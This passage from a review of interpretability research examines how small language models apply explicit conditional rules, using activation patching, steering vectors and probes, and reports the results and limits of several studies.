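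Gemma-3-4B showed this pattern with English prompts in layers 20 to 22 of 34. Patches from the prompt with both changes switched the answer to "cat" at least 97% of the time, and patches from the swapped rule never did. The pattern reversed at layer 23, where patches from the swapped rule switched the answer 99% of the time and patches from the prompt with both changes never did, so by then the activation carried the answer word.

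Thavarasa and Sukumar set a criterion before running the full experiment. For each model and language, they took the layer where patching from the prompt with the new number had the strongest effect. At that layer, patching from the prompt with both changes had to switch the answer at least 60% of the time, and patching from the prompt with the swapped rule could switch it at most 20% of the time. Seventeen of the 18 combinations passed, and Qwen3-8B in Tamil failed at 57%. It would have passed at a slightly earlier layer, so the failure probably comes from how the criterion chose the layer rather than from Tamil itself.

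This is good evidence that the models first work out something about the condition, in a form that doesn't depend on which word the rule attaches to it, rather than going straight from the number to a word. It is less certain that this is the verdict "true" or "false". The activation might instead carry the number itself, or the fact that it is small, and the model would then test that in the base run and still answer "cat". Patching between rules with different thresholds would settle this. Thavarasa and Sukumar name this experiment but did not run it. For example, 4 meets the condition "greater than 3" but not "greater than 5". Copying its activation from a prompt with the first rule into one with the second would make the model answer "dog" if the activation carried a verdict, and "cat" if it carried the number.

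They offer two pieces of evidence for the verdict. Patching at the number's position worked best around layers 14 and 15 and had no effect by layer 20. A single direction learned from true and false cases reproduced 67% of the full patch's effect, while a random direction reproduced 3%. But the first result shows only that the information had moved, and doesn't show what it was. With a threshold of 5, a direction that separates true from false also separates large numbers from small ones.

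The pattern also appeared in Gemma-3-4B with the answer words "block" and "allow", with two-token answers, and with a rule that had three outcomes. The tests on other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel, are weaker evidence because they used patches only from a prompt with a new number or letter, which changes the condition and the answer together.

### No general component for choosing the word

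Thavarasa and Sukumar also looked for a part of the model that turns the verdict into a word, whichever two words the prompt uses. They trained a small set of directions in the activation so that patching them would switch the answer between "dog" and "cat". This worked on every English test item in all three models. But when they patched the same directions on prompts with "fox" and "owl", the answer switched at most 1.3% of the time.

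Training on two pairs of words at once, "dog"/"cat" and "block"/"allow", didn't help with "fox" and "owl" either. It worked up to 46% of the time for "flag" and "approve", perhaps because these words resemble "block" and "allow". In Gemma-3-4B, directions learned in English also worked almost perfectly in Tamil and Chinese prompts that kept the words "dog" and "cat". The directions were therefore tied to the words and not to the language of the rule. Only the test on new words showed that the perfect score on "dog" and "cat" didn't reflect a general mechanism.

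A general mechanism may still exist in a form that these methods can't detect. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) give a reason to take this seriously in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. They kept the query the same and changed the instruction, asking for an animal's typical color or whether it can fly. They then gave OLMo-2 models the query without the instruction and inserted activations saved from the instruction's last token. Inserting them at two layers together often helped more than the sum of their separate effects. So a part of the model that seems unimportant when patched alone may matter when combined with another.

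### What the worked examples leave open

A model in *Test, then Route* could infer the rule from the eight worked examples without reading the written instruction. In Webson and Pavlick's tests, labelled examples similarly made the wording of the instruction nearly irrelevant. *Test, then Route* therefore shows how a model applies a rule, but not whether the model picked it up from the instruction, the examples or both. Repeating the experiment without examples would show whether the written rule alone produces the same pattern, provided the models could still solve the task.

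They also kept only items for which the model answered all four prompts correctly, and every combination of model and language had to reach 85% accuracy. These requirements make the patches interpretable, but the results describe only cases where the model succeeded. The models are small by current standards, and the condition in the main rule is about as simple as possible. Real prompts contain rules such as "if the request asks for medical advice, refuse", where it is difficult to decide whether the condition holds.

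### Replacing the instruction with its effect

Researchers can also use paired prompts to change a model's behavior. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran many requests with and without an instruction, such as one to answer in lowercase. For each pair, they subtracted the last-token activations without the instruction from those with it, then averaged the differences. Adding this average, called a steering vector, to the model's activations on a new request should have some of the instruction's effect, even though the prompt doesn't contain it.

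Without any instruction, four models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters met format constraints from IFEval by accident around 10% of the time. Steering alone raised this to around 30%, and the written instruction alone raised it to 60–90%. Steering worked better for adjusting length. As Stolfo and colleagues increased the strength of a vector for brevity, the plot of an imaginary film shrank from 324 words to 23.

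A vector meant to ban a word made the word more likely. The prompts with the ban also mentioned the word, and the vector had evidently captured the mention more than the ban. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by computing a vector for including the word and subtracting it. Other paired prompts can have the same problem, since two prompts that differ in one instruction also differ in every word of that instruction.

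*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of steering, including one that uses the same kind of averaged difference. The tests cover 200 questions and five constraints: use only lowercase, write one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with "Hope this helps!" A response also had to be coherent and answer the question, as judged by a language model. The table gives average success rates.

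| Model | No instruction | Best steering method | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

The steering scores are probably too high, because Cai and colleagues chose the best layer and strength for each constraint on the same 200 questions they used for the reported scores. Even so, no steering method produced the fixed ending in any model. Stolfo and colleagues also failed to steer models toward required endings, and suggested that averaging blurred the endings because each prompt asked for a different one. That can't explain this failure, because the ending was always the same. A constant push may work better for a property of the whole text, like lowercase, than for a sentence that has to appear once and at the right moment.

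### Information that a model holds but does not use

One steering method in *RealControlBench* first looks for attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, whose activity reveals whether the prompt contains the instruction. In Qwen3-8B, 650 of the 1,152 heads perfectly revealed the fixed-ending instruction on 40 validation examples. But shifting the activity of 48 selected heads never produced the ending. The heads may only have been responding to superficial differences between the prompts, as Cai and colleagues point out, so being able to read a condition from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it.

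Patching can test whether a model uses information in its activations, which makes it helpful for studying failures. Li, Krishnan and Padman took prompts that stated the requirement outright, such as that the car must be at the car wash, and copied an activation from them into the model's runs on the original questions. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting wrong one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it made almost no difference, although a classifier trained on that model's activations could tell with 88% accuracy whether the requirement applied.

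Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the requirement internally but doesn't use it in its decision. This is plausible but not certain, because the classifier compared prompts with different wording and may have detected the wording rather than the requirement. The patch also replaced only one layer's activation, and the OLMo-2 results suggest that this can miss a joint effect.

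A behavioral score would record the same error whether a model misjudged a condition or judged it correctly but did not use it. The four-prompt design could help distinguish the two when the rule is explicit. If a model outputs "dog" when the swapped rule requires "cat", it may have misjudged the number or fallen back on the usual word, and activations from the middle layers could indicate which. Thavarasa and Sukumar excluded these items, so nobody has yet used the design to explain a failure. Outside researchers also cannot try it on the leading commercial models, because patching requires access to a model's activations.
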